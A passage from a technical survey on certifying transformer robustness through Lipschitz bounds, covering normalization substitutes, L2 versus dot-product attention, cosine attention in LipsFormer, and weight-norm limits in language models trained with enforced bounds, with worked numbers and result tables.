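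Batch normalization, an older substitute, rescales each feature during training using the mean and standard deviation of that feature across a batch of examples. After training it uses stored averages, so it is a fixed linear map plus a constant, and a verifier can merge it into the neighboring weight matrix. This makes it as convenient for bound propagation as mean-only normalization, and it still controls the scale of the vectors during training. However, its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of gain to stored standard deviation, which can be large. For example, a feature with a gain of 1 and a stored standard deviation of 0.05 gives a constant of at least 20. Baroni and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that batch normalization performs worse than layer normalization in language models, because the statistics at training time differ from those at inference.

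Zhu and colleagues proposed a newer substitute, Dynamic Tanh, in 2025. It replaces the normalization layer with the function tanh(αx), where α is learned, and applies it to each component separately. Kanavalau and colleagues describe its performance as competitive in several transformer settings. They also mention Derf, a 2026 proposal from the same line of work that uses another bounded function.

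Dynamic Tanh could make verification easier because it contains no division and no product of varying quantities, and the verifier of Shi et al. already includes linear bounds for tanh. Each output lies between −1 and 1 before the gain, so the vectors that enter attention again have bounded length. The Lipschitz constant is the absolute value of α times the largest gain and does not depend on a smoothing constant. The disadvantage compared with mean-only normalization is that Dynamic Tanh applies a nonlinear function to each component. Baroni et al. and Kanavalau et al. discuss Dynamic Tanh only as an alternative to their own methods, and neither group measured the radius a verifier can certify for a model that uses it.

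## Replacing dot-product attention with distance-based attention

In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021), Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that the sensitivity of dot-product attention has no upper limit when token vectors can be arbitrarily long. They proposed L2 attention, which has a finite Lipschitz constant for a fixed number of tokens.

### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

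The proof uses a token whose value is zero. With one attention head, tokens that are single numbers, and all learned weights set to 1, the output for token i is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, a weighted average of all tokens in which the attention weights Pᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ is zero, every score xᵢxⱼ is zero no matter how large the other tokens are, so the attention weights are equal and the output is the plain average of the tokens.

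The derivative of this output with respect to the token itself is

∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢᵢ(xᵢ − m)xᵢ + Var + Pᵢᵢ,

where m and Var are the mean and variance of the tokens under the attention weights. At xᵢ = 0 the first term vanishes. For the three tokens 0, s and −s, the variance is 2s²/3 and each weight is 1/3, so the derivative at the zero token is 2s²/3 + 1/3. It is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be any number, no finite constant covers all inputs.

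Moving the zero token slightly redistributes its attention weights. With s = 10, moving it from 0 to 0.1 raises its weight on the token at 10 from 33% to 66% and lowers its weight on the token at −10 from 33% to 9%. The output moves from 0 to 5.8, which is 58 times as far as the input moved.

Kim and colleagues extend the argument to tokens with many components, where the variance becomes a covariance matrix, and to every p-norm. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't bound the derivative, because some other token value then makes the query zero. Using several heads doesn't bound it either, since the layer's output is a linear combination of the heads' outputs. When they used an optimizer to search for inputs that give a trained layer a large derivative, the derivative kept growing.

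The spread of the tokens causes the problem. With two tokens fixed at s and −s and a separate query q, the output is s·tanh(sq), whose maximum slope is s². *Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) generalizes this case, proving that attention is globally Lipschitz in its query exactly when the tokens it attends to satisfy strong sub-Gaussianity, a condition that limits their spread even after softmax reweights them. Any finite set of fixed tokens meets this condition, but an attacker who perturbs an image or a sentence moves the keys as well as the queries.

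### Bounds for dot-product attention on limited inputs

The theorem of Kim and colleagues applies to inputs of unbounded size. If the length of token vectors is limited, as it is by standard layer normalization, dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. They considered relying on this limit, but noted that knowing the constant is finite is of little use without a tight bound on it, and that the limit differs from layer to layer because it depends on the parameters of earlier layers.

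Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived an explicit bound. For n tokens of length at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix and A is the product of the key and query matrices divided by the square root of the head's width. For attention in which each token sees only earlier ones, as in language models that generate text, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1.

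A common vision transformer uses 197 tokens, one for each of 196 image patches and one for the class. Suppose the head has width 64 and every weight matrix has spectral norm 1, so that ‖A‖ is at most 1/8. Standard normalization with a gain of 1 gives a token with 768 components a length of √768, or about 27.7, and the bound is then about 4,700. The bound would be about 1,500 for tokens of length 15.5, the average that Castin and colleagues found in one BERT model, and 25 for tokens of length 1.

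They also proved that growth with √n is unavoidable in the worst case. For token lengths and weights like those in BERT and GPT-2, and an identity value matrix, some input has a local constant of at least √(n − 1)/2. This lower bound is only 7 for 197 tokens, so the true worst case for a given head may be far below the upper bound.

In their measurements on text, the local constant of BERT and of a randomly initialized GPT-2 grew roughly with the fourth root of the sequence length, slower than the square-root growth on inputs constructed to be sensitive. In the pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because the length of the token vectors was correlated with the length of the text.

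The dependence on R is also usually weaker than in the formula. For almost every arrangement of tokens, if all tokens grow by a common factor, each token eventually attends to just one other token and the local constant stops growing. In exceptional arrangements, the constant grows with R². A certificate has to cover these exceptions because the perturbation region around an ordinary input may contain one.

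A bound for a particular input can use the attention weights at that input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bounded the local slope of one head by

‖W^V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖).

Here W^V is the value matrix, X holds the tokens, P holds the attention weights, and M(Pᵢ) is the matrix of derivatives of softmax for row i. The norm of M(Pᵢ) never exceeds ½. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves this bound for all p-norms and reports smaller values for the attention scores of ViT, GPT-2 and Qwen3 models.

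Yudin and colleagues tighten the limit to p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row. The value is 0.5 if two tokens share all the weight equally, 0.02 if one token has 99% and another 1%, and 0.005 if 197 tokens have equal weights. Attention is therefore least sensitive when it is almost entirely on one token or spread evenly over many. On attention maps from ViT-L, a large vision transformer, this expression exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average, while the earlier expression, 2p₁(1 − p₁), exceeded it by 85%.

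Hu and colleagues published an older bound in 2024, which Luo and colleagues reproduce. It uses only the norms of the inputs and weights and grows with n². The three tokens 0, 10 and −10 with unit weights show how far the formulas differ.

| Quantity | Value for tokens 0, 10, −10 | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact local slope | 67 | This input |
| Yudin and colleagues | 134 | This input |
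| Castin and colleagues | 625 | Any three tokens between −10 and 10 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4,800 | This input |

The ranking of the formulas can change for long sequences because Yudin and colleagues' bound can grow linearly with the sequence length n in the worst case. However, they report that their bound is tighter than Castin and colleagues' for ViT-L on ImageNet images.

A certificate requires a bound on the slope everywhere within the radius, not just at one input. With the other two tokens at 10 and −10, a token at 1 puts 99.99% of its attention weight on the token at 10, and its slope is 0.009. If it moves to 0, the slope rises to 67. A verifier therefore has to bound the attention weights over the whole region, which again requires bound propagation. Yudin and colleagues instead used their formula as a training penalty to reduce the sensitivity of each attention layer. They report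 better adversarial metrics on two image datasets, but these metrics do not prove robustness.

Dividing the attention output by a proven bound on its Lipschitz constant would reduce that constant to at most 1. Castin and colleagues warn against doing this with a bound that holds for every sequence length. Their own such bound is ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)exp(2‖A‖R²), which is about 10⁸⁶ for the head with ‖A‖ = 1/8 and R = 27.7. In a vision transformer the number of tokens n is fixed, so a designer could instead divide by the bound that grows with √n.

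Even then, something has to limit R. Standard layer normalization does so but adds a large Lipschitz constant of its own, and mean-only normalization doesn't limit R at all. Attention that is Lipschitz on unbounded inputs avoids this problem because it doesn't need a limit on R.

### Scores from distances

L2 attention uses the weights

Pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖xᵢᵀW^Q − xⱼᵀW^K‖² / √(D/H)),

where D is the number of components per token, H is the number of heads, and W^Q and W^K are the query and key matrices. A token gives more weight to tokens whose keys lie close to its query, and the weight of a distant key falls off very quickly.

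The change to the scores is smaller than it looks. For a query q and a key k,

−‖q − k‖² = 2q·k − ‖q‖² − ‖k‖².

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every key in the row, so it cancels in softmax. This leaves 2q·k − ‖k‖², which is twice the dot product minus a penalty on long keys. If all keys have the same length, the penalty cancels too. *EcoTransformer* (2025) notes that attention based on squared distances is equivalent to dot-product attention when queries and keys are normalized, as in cosine attention.

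For the tokens 0, s and −s with unit weights, the penalty keeps the derivative of the zero token's output bounded as s grows. The zero token now gives weight 1 to itself and e^(−s²) to each of the others before normalization, so the derivative becomes (1 + 4s²e^(−s²))/(1 + 2e^(−s²)).

| s | Derivative with dot products | Derivative with L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
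| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

For this arrangement, the derivative with L2 attention never exceeds 1.65 and comes closest to that value when s is about 1.35. Tokens much farther away receive almost no weight, so they have little effect on the output.

### Why the query and key weights must match

Distance scores alone do not make attention Lipschitz. Kim and colleagues prove that L2 attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the query and key matrices differ and the key matrix has full rank. For example, suppose tokens are single numbers and a token x has query 2x, key x and value x. For the two tokens t and 3t, the first token's query is 2t, which is halfway between the keys t and 3t, so both weights are ½ however large t is. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is ½ − t², or −9,999.5 for t = 100.

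In distance-based attention, a token can give itself little weight because its query can lie far from its own key. Setting W^Q = W^K, which Kim and colleagues call tying the weights, makes each token's query and key coincide. The token's score for itself is then zero, the largest possible value. Any other token at distance z, measured after projection and scaling, gets at most e^(−z²) times the weight that the token gives itself.

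The proof uses this to limit the variance of the projected tokens under the attention weights, the quantity that grew without limit for dot products. The variance is at most the average squared distance from token i,

Σⱼ zⱼ²exp(−zⱼ²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ²)),

where both sums run over the other N − 1 tokens. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that this expression is largest when all the other tokens lie at the same distance. Its maximum c satisfies

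c · e^(c + 1) = N − 1.

The solution grows more slowly than log N. It is 2.13 for 50 tokens, 3.14 for 197 and 4.22 for 785.

The theorem also requires each head to multiply the tokens by A = W^Q(W^Q)ᵀ/√(D/H) before applying the value matrix. A head usually projects tokens to fewer components, for example from 768 to 64, so differences in some directions do not affect the distances. Two tokens may be close after projection but far apart in one of these directions. Without multiplication by A, a value matrix that uses that direction can make the output vary widely.

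For example, suppose tokens have two components and the distances depend only on the first. If the tokens are (0, 0), (1, s) and (−1, −s), moving the first token along the first component changes the second component of its output at a rate of 0.85s, which grows without bound as s increases. Multiplying by A removes the second component from the output. Kim and colleagues expect the extra matrix to do little harm because a freely learned value matrix follows it, but the theorem does not cover an implementation that leaves it out.

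### The bound for one layer and for several

With c as above, the Euclidean bound for the full layer is

K₂ ≤ √N/√(D/H) · (4c + 1) · √(Σₕ ‖W^{Q,h}‖⁴‖W^{V,h}‖²) · ‖W^O‖,

where h numbers the heads and W^O is the matrix that combines their outputs. If distance is the largest change in any component, the bound is

K∞ ≤ (4c + 1/√(D/H)) · maxₕ(‖W^{Q,h}‖∞‖(W^{Q,h})ᵀ‖∞) · maxₕ‖(W^{V,h})ᵀ‖∞ · ‖(W^O)ᵀ‖∞,

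where ‖·‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix. For fixed weights, the Euclidean bound grows in proportion to √N log N and the other bound in proportion to log N.

The Euclidean formula above uses ‖W^{Q,h}‖⁴, but the theorem as printed has ‖W^{Q,h}‖². The fourth power follows from the paper's proof, which bounds each head by a multiple of ‖W^{Q,h}‖² and then squares this bound under the root. It also matches how the bound should scale, since doubling W^Q multiplies a head's true constant by exactly four. The two versions give the same bound when the spectral norm is 1. When it is 2, the printed formula gives half the correct bound, so a certified radius based on it could be twice what the proof supports.

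For N = 197 and one head of width 64 with unit spectral norms, c is 3.135. The bound is the product of √197/8, which is 1.754, and 4c + 1, which is 13.54, so it is about 24. With 12 such heads, the sum under the root has 12 terms instead of one, which raises the bound to about 82.

For the same single head, the dot-product bound of Castin and colleagues was 4,700 for tokens of length 27.7. The comparison favors L2 attention, because with unit spectral norms the extra matrix A can shrink the tokens by a factor of eight or more. A value matrix eight times larger would compensate for an eightfold shrinkage and raise the L2 bound to 190. That is still about 25 times smaller than the dot-product bound, and it holds for tokens of any length.

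Much of the bound comes from the factor √N. The output at any single token can move at most 13.54/8, or about 1.7, times as far as the input. The bound for all 197 outputs together allows for the same perturbation moving each of them by this maximum, which adds the factor √197. Kim and colleagues searched numerically for the most sensitive inputs to a layer with one-component tokens and found growth that looked closer to log N. The search was difficult even for short sequences, so they leave open whether the Euclidean bound can be tightened.

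There is better evidence for the bound on the largest single change. For sequences of 100 to 1,000 one-component tokens, the highest sensitivity found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound, though a gap remained. Both bounds also hold when a mask hides some tokens, provided that every token attends to itself. N can then be the number of visible tokens.

Even when each layer has a finite constant, the product across layers is large. The next table shows the result of adding 1 for each residual connection, multiplying the layers' bounds and applying the margin rule to an input with a logit margin of 5. The calculation omits the feed-forward layers, whose residual connections would increase the product further.

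| Attention layers | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 613 | 0.0058 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 0.00023 |
| 12 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

A global certificate therefore requires replacing the scores, but this alone doesn't make the certificate useful. Because the bound on attention's Lipschitz constant depends only on the weights and the number of tokens, a designer can divide the attention output by it. Each layer with its residual connection then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. For 12 layers, the product of these bounds falls to 4,096, and the certified radius in the example rises to 0.0009. CertViT, a later method, certifies image classifiers that use L2 attention.

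### What the changes cost on Penn Treebank

Kim and colleagues wanted to build invertible networks, not to certify predictions. Invertible networks allow the input to be recovered from the output and are useful for modeling probability distributions. The residual map x + f(x) is invertible if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. A program can then recover x from the output y by repeatedly computing y − f(x) from its latest estimate of x. In their tests with random weights, this procedure recovered the inputs with L2 attention when they scaled down the attention branch enough, but it failed with dot-product attention.

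Their language-modeling experiment tested how much the constraint reduces prediction quality. They trained transformers with eight heads and 512 components per token to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, using sequences of at most 288 characters. They again measured cross-entropy loss, this time on test text. They made the changes one at a time and tuned the learning-rate schedule for each model.

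Replacing dot products with distances while keeping separate query and key matrices left the test loss almost unchanged. Tying the matrices raised it slightly. Tying also removes parameters, but doubling the width of the shared matrix to restore the original number did not improve the loss. The restriction itself, and not just the smaller model, therefore seems to limit what the layer can express. Dividing the layer's output by its Lipschitz bound raised the loss noticeably at equal depth. This experiment used the bound on the largest change in any single coordinate because it is tighter than the Euclidean bound.

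In a further comparison, all models were trained with a fixed learning rate. "Contractive" in the next table means tied L2 attention divided by its bound.

| Layers | Dot product | L2, tied | L2, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
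| 14 | failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

With four or more layers, tied L2 attention has a per-character loss within 0.01 of dot-product attention's at every depth where both trained successfully. At 10 layers, the contractive model's loss is 0.047 higher than the dot-product model's, which means the geometric mean probability it assigns to the correct character is about 5% lower. The best contractive model has 16 layers, and its loss is within 0.012 of that of the best dot-product model, which has eight.

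Adding layers to recover the lost prediction quality loosens the global Lipschitz bound, which weakens certificates based on it. If each attention layer with its residual connection contributes a factor of 2, going from eight layers to 16 raises the bound from 256 to 65,536. The extra layers do not affect invertibility, because each layer only has to be invertible on its own.

Dot-product models deeper than 10 layers failed to train, while both L2 versions trained stably up to 18 layers, the most that fit on one GPU. The failure depends on the fixed learning rate, since deep dot-product transformers normally need a schedule that raises the rate gradually and then lowers it. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to dot-product attention being more sensitive to its inputs. In trained one-layer models given inputs that included a zero token, dot-product attention produced outputs with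 a much wider range than the inputs, while the outputs of L2 attention stayed in a similar range.

Each entry in the table is the lowest test loss reached during training, which makes all the models look slightly better than they would if the researchers had chosen the stopping point on separate data. The table has one figure per configuration, so differences of about 0.01 may be due to chance. The experiment supports the conclusion that tied L2 attention raises test loss only a little on a small language task and that dividing by the bound raises it more. It did not measure verified accuracy or the effect of either change on image classification.

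### Running cost and later uses

L2 attention took about as long to train as dot-product attention. One epoch of training a five-layer model took 110 seconds with dot products, 108 seconds with tied L2 attention and 127 seconds with the contractive version. Computing the squared lengths of queries and keys adds little computation to the matrix multiplications that both kinds of attention need. The contractive version must also compute its bound and propagate gradients through it, since treating the bound as a constant during training gave slightly worse results.

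Larger models usually rely on fused kernels, which are programs that compute attention without storing the full matrix of scores. These kernels compute scores as dot products. L2 attention can use them if each vector is extended by one component, so that each query q becomes (2q, 1) and each key k becomes (k, −‖k‖²). The dot product of the extended vectors is 2q·k − ‖k‖², which gives the same softmax weights as the negative squared distance.

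*Scalable Peptide Design via Memory-Efficient Equivariant Transformer* (2026) uses this kind of extension in a model for molecules. The model subtracts a squared distance from the ordinary dot product, but measures that distance between three-dimensional coordinates rather than between queries and keys. It carries the distance term in nine extra entries per head and can still use fused kernels. The bound of Kim and colleagues does not apply to its scores because they still include the unrestricted dot product.

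*Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) uses a simplified L2 attention on graph data so that the scores depend on the lengths of queries and keys as well as the angle between them. The simplified version is dot-product attention with a bias added to the scores. PyTorch accepts such a bias as an attention mask, so the change is easy to try in existing code, but a certificate still requires tied weights and the extra matrix A.

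*EcoTransformer* replaces squared distances with the sum of absolute differences between query and key components, which avoids multiplication in the scores. This could also help exact encoding, because each absolute difference is piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program can represent the scores without quadratic constraints. The encoding would still have to handle the exponential in softmax and the products in the weighted sum of values.

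## Bounding the sensitivity of the whole transformer

Even if every attention and feed-forward branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the residual additions in 12 blocks raise the bound for the whole transformer to about 17 million. Lowering this bound requires weaker residual branches, limits on the weight matrices, and attention with a finite Lipschitz constant.

Qi and colleagues combined these changes in LipsFormer, an image classifier that satisfies the limits when training starts. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues enforced limits on language models after every training step in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). Neither group reported verified accuracy for a transformer, so their results show how small a bound can be and how much that reduces prediction quality.

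### Weighted residual branches

LipsFormer replaces the residual addition x + f(x) with

x + α ⊙ f(x),

where α is a learned vector with one weight per component. If the branch f has Lipschitz constant L, the addition has a bound of 1 + max|α| · L. For a network with M branches, Qi and colleagues set every weight to 1/M at the start of training. The bound for the whole network is then

(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ,

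where κ is the largest constant of any branch. With κ = 1 and 24 branches the bound is 2.66, and it stays below e, or 2.72, at any depth.

A general result of Luo and colleagues helps explain the size of the reduction. Their bound for a network with skip connections is the sum of the constants of all routes from input to output. The signal can go through or around the branch at each residual addition, so 24 additions create 2²⁴ routes. Every route contributes 1 when the additions are plain and the branch constants are 1, but a route through k branches contributes only 1/24ᵏ when each branch is weighted by 1/24.

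Small residual weights cannot make up for a sensitive branch, because the limit e^κ grows exponentially with κ and is already about 22,000 at κ = 10. The residual weights also change during training. In LipsFormer, their average size grows and then levels off. Qi and colleagues point out that a designer could restrict these weights to a fixed range, but they don't do this in their own models.

They also use DropPath, which skips randomly chosen branches during training, and argue that it lowers the Lipschitz bound. This doesn't help with certification, because the finished model runs all its branches.

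### Cosine attention

LipsFormer's attention rescales queries, keys and values to nearly unit length. If u is a token's query before rescaling, the new query is

q = u / √(‖u‖² + ε),

with the same formula for keys and values. The smoothing constant ε keeps the denominator above zero. The output for token i is then

ν Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(τ qᵢ·kⱼ),

where τ sets the range of the scores and ν scales the output. Qi and colleagues use τ = 12, so the scores lie between −12 and 12. One attention weight can still be e²⁴, or 26 billion, times another, which lets a token attend almost entirely to one other token. Unlike L2 attention, cosine attention doesn't require equal query and key matrices.

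The values need rescaling too, because otherwise a small change in a query could move the output between two values that are arbitrarily far apart, as in dot-product attention.

Like standard layer normalization, the rescaling has a largest slope of 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 0.000001. Moving u from 0 to a length of 0.001 then changes the length of q from 0 to 0.71. Qi and colleagues prove the Euclidean bound

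(2ν/√ε) · [N(N − 1)τ‖W^K‖ + (N − 1)τ‖W^Q‖ + N‖W^V‖]

for one head and N tokens. With N = 197, ν = 1 and unit spectral norms, this is 930 million.

Most of that number comes from the proof technique. The rescaled values have length at most 1, so their spread under any attention weights is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a token's output therefore moves by at most the root mean square of its score changes, plus the average movement of the values. A change in one query affects only that token's output, while a change in one key or value can affect all N outputs, which adds a factor of √N. This gives the smaller bound

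(ν/√ε) · [τ‖W^Q‖ + √N(τ‖W^K‖ + ‖W^V‖)],

which is about 195,000 in the same example. It also confirms that the published bound is valid. The published derivation bounds the movement of a single output token and leaves out the step to all N of them, but its other steps are loose enough to cover the gap.

Both versions of the bound contain the factor 1/√ε. The output can actually be this sensitive, since it moves 1,000 times as far as the tokens when they are all zero and move together. A larger ε would reduce this factor. If typical queries have length 8, setting ε = 1 gives them a length of 0.99 after rescaling, which hardly changes the model, and lowers the smaller bound from 195,000 to 195. Qi and colleagues do not report testing larger values. Their published code instead sets ε to zero, which removes the guarantee.

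For a fixed number of tokens, cosine attention is globally Lipschitz, meaning that one finite constant holds for inputs of any magnitude. A certificate for an image classifier can use that constant. No single constant holds for all sequence lengths. If every token attends to the same one, changing that token's value changes all N outputs, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new outputs grows with √N. The bound for L2 attention also grows with the number of tokens.

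### Limits on the weight matrices

The constants of both kinds of branch depend on the spectral norms of their weight matrices. LipsFormer uses spectral initialization, which divides each randomly chosen matrix in its convolutions and feed-forward layers by its largest singular value:

W ← W/σ₁(W).

Each of these linear maps then starts with a constant of exactly 1, but the optimizer can enlarge the matrices, and with them the constant, from the first step on. One can still compute a valid bound from the final weights, but it may be large.

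A designer can instead control the matrices' singular values throughout training. Luo and colleagues describe a penalty on the squared spectral norms, which discourages large norms but still allows them. Repeating the division by σ₁ during training prevents them. A designer can also keep the matrices close to orthogonal, so that all their singular values are near 1 and signals do not shrink as they pass through many layers.

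### Bounds for 12 blocks

The next table applies the formulas to a transformer with 12 blocks, 24 residual branches and 197 tokens. The last column gives the radius from the margin rule, assuming a logit margin of 5. The margin would differ from model to model, so the radii only indicate the scale.

| Design | Lipschitz bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Plain residual additions, all branch constants 1 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
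| Residual weights 1/24, all branch constants 1 | 2.66 | 1.3 |
| Residual weights grown to 0.5 for attention and 0.15 for feed-forward layers, all branch constants 1 | 694 | 0.005 |
| Residual weights 1/24, all branch constants 4 | 40 | 0.09 |
| Residual weights 1/24, all branch constants 16 | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Residual weights 1/24, cosine attention with ε = 0.000001, feed-forward constants 1 | 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
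| Same, with ε = 1 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

A feed-forward branch has a constant of 4 when both its matrices have spectral norm 2, and 16 when both have norm 4. The residual weights in the third row are typical of the largest entries that Newhouse and colleagues found after training their own version of LipsFormer. Each change alone can make a useful radius too small to use.

The last two rows use the smaller of the two bounds for cosine attention and show that a finite constant is far from enough. To match the second row, a designer would have to cancel the attention bound by setting ν to 1/195 for ε = 1, or to about 1/195,000 for ε = 0.000001. At the smaller ν, attention would contribute almost nothing to the output.

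### LipsFormer on ImageNet

Qi and colleagues built LipsFormer versions of Swin and CSwin, two vision transformers that restrict attention to parts of the image. They trained these versions for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

| Size | Swin | LipsFormer-Swin | CSwin | LipsFormer-CSwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 81.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
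| Small | 83.0% | 83.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| Base | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 84.6% |

LipsFormer has higher clean accuracy in every pair, but the Lipschitz changes may not be the reason. It also adds convolutions to each block and has slightly more parameters. In an ablation with the tiny CSwin version, removing the convolutions lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, about as much as LipsFormer's advantage over CSwin at that size.

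The ablation used 100 epochs of training. Except in a separate test, it did not use warmup, the usual practice of gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training.

| Component | Results |
|---|---|
| Attention | Cosine 81.6%, L2 81.3%, dot product diverged |
| Normalization | CenterNorm 81.6%, none 80.3%, standard did not converge |
| Residual weight at the start | 0.1: 81.4%, 0.2: 81.6%, 0.3: 81.3%, 0.4: diverged |
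| Weight initialization | Spectral 81.6%, Xavier 81.6%, truncated normal 81.3% |
| Convolutions | Two per block 81.6%, none 80.7% |

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.2 points. The difference between cosine and L2 attention could be due to chance, and spectral initialization does no better than Xavier initialization, a standard random method that ignores spectral norms. Mean subtraction alone gains 1.3 points over no normalization. Dot-product attention and standard normalization failed in this architecture when it was trained without warmup, which ordinary vision transformers use.

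The most accurate residual weight in the ablation, 0.2, is a poor choice for a certificate. The tiny CSwin version has 25 blocks, so it has at least 50 residual additions. With branch constants of 1, a weight of 0.2 gives a bound of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000, while a weight of 0.1 gives about 117. Their accuracies differ only within sampling error, so 0.1 would be the better choice.

LipsFormer's accuracy therefore shows that a vision transformer can be accurate without the variance division, dot-product scores and full-strength residual branches. These models' bounds could grow during training, so the result does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by keeping the bound small until the end.

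### Attention and residual additions in the Newhouse models

Newhouse and colleagues keep dot-product attention and limit the size of its inputs. They measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of components. The size of a whole input is the largest RMS of any token, so a perturbation of size r may change every token by up to r at once. The corresponding norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's RMS. This equals the spectral norm if the matrix is square.

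Their attention computes

⅓ · softmax(QKᵀ/d) V,

where d is the width of the head. Standard attention divides by √d. If queries and keys have an RMS of at most 1, their dot product is at most d, so the scores lie between −1 and 1. Building on earlier work by Large and colleagues, they prove that the output before the factor ⅓ moves by at most

‖Δv‖ + ‖v‖‖k‖‖Δq‖ + ‖v‖‖q‖‖Δk‖,

where each norm is the largest RMS over all tokens. If the vectors and the weight norms are at most 1, each of the three terms is at most the movement of the input, and the factor ⅓ brings the constant down to 1. The bound does not grow with sequence length, because a weighted average of values never moves farther than the value that moves most.

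The disadvantage is that attention can hardly focus on any one token. With scores between −1 and 1, the largest weight in a row is at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest. Among 256 tokens, no token can receive more than 2.8% of the attention. Larger query and key matrices or a larger scale for the scores would relax this limit, but either change would raise the sensitivity bound.

For the residual additions, Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average. With 24 branches it is

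(23/24) · x + (1/24) · f(x).

If f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the average, and the bound for all 24 additions together is 1 instead of 2.66. Most of that improvement comes from rescaling, which also shrinks the logit margin, so it increases the certified radius only slightly. The average also keeps the RMS of every token at or below 1, provided the branch outputs stay within that limit, and the models' attention needs this. The models contain no normalization layers, and they divide GELU by its largest slope, 1.1289, to give it a Lipschitz constant of 1.

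### Enforcing the weight limits

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways to control the norms of weight matrices, combined with two optimizers. AdamW, a common default, has no fixed limit on how much one step can change a matrix's spectral norm. Muon, a newer optimizer, limits the spectral norm of each update to at most the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay multiplies each matrix by 1 − λη at every step, so with Muon, a matrix of norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after the step. A norm that starts at or below 1/λ therefore stays there.

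Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value whenever that value exceeds a cap, which shrinks all the other singular values too. The spectral soft cap, one of their new methods, applies two polynomials to all singular values at once:

p₁(x) = x − ax³, followed by p₂(x) = x + ax³.

They choose the strength a so that the largest singular value cannot exceed the cap after a step. For a cap of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a is about 0.16. A singular value that has risen to 1.1 returns to 1, while one of 0.5 only falls to 0.498. Spectral normalization would reduce the 0.5 to 0.455. A third method, the spectral hard cap, approximates exact clipping of the singular values.

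The tests used small feed-forward classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With Muon, only these three methods came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy, and their Lipschitz bounds were lower. Pushing all singular values toward 1 reduced accuracy more, which is evidence against using near-orthogonal matrices in this setting.

In another comparison on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with Muon and the soft cap had a sensitivity bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both classified about 45% of the clean images correctly, but the Muon classifier kept more of its accuracy when Newhouse and colleagues attacked 2,000 test images. These attacks do not certify robustness, and the two models differ in optimizer as well as in weight control.

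### Results on Shakespeare and web text

In the smaller of their two transformer experiments, the models predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. A model with three blocks and a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A widely used baseline by Andrej Karpathy has six blocks and a loss of 1.47, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that its settings may be poorly tuned. Their lowest loss was 1.20, with a bound of 6.02.

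These bounds apply to changes in the embeddings, and they measure both the embeddings and the logits by RMS. To use them in the margin rule, one has to convert the logits back to Euclidean distance, which adds a factor of √V for V possible characters or tokens. The certified radius, as an RMS change at every position, is

m / (√(2V) · K).

The Shakespeare data has 65 characters. With K = 2 and a margin of 2, the radius is 0.088, or about 9% of the size of an embedding whose RMS is 1. Two unrelated embeddings of that size are about 1.4 apart, so a certificate with this radius wouldn't cover replacing one letter with another. Newhouse and colleagues don't report margins or certified radii, so the typical radius for their model is unknown.

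The larger experiment trained models with 145 million parameters and 12 blocks on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. It started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
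|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | Infinite | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
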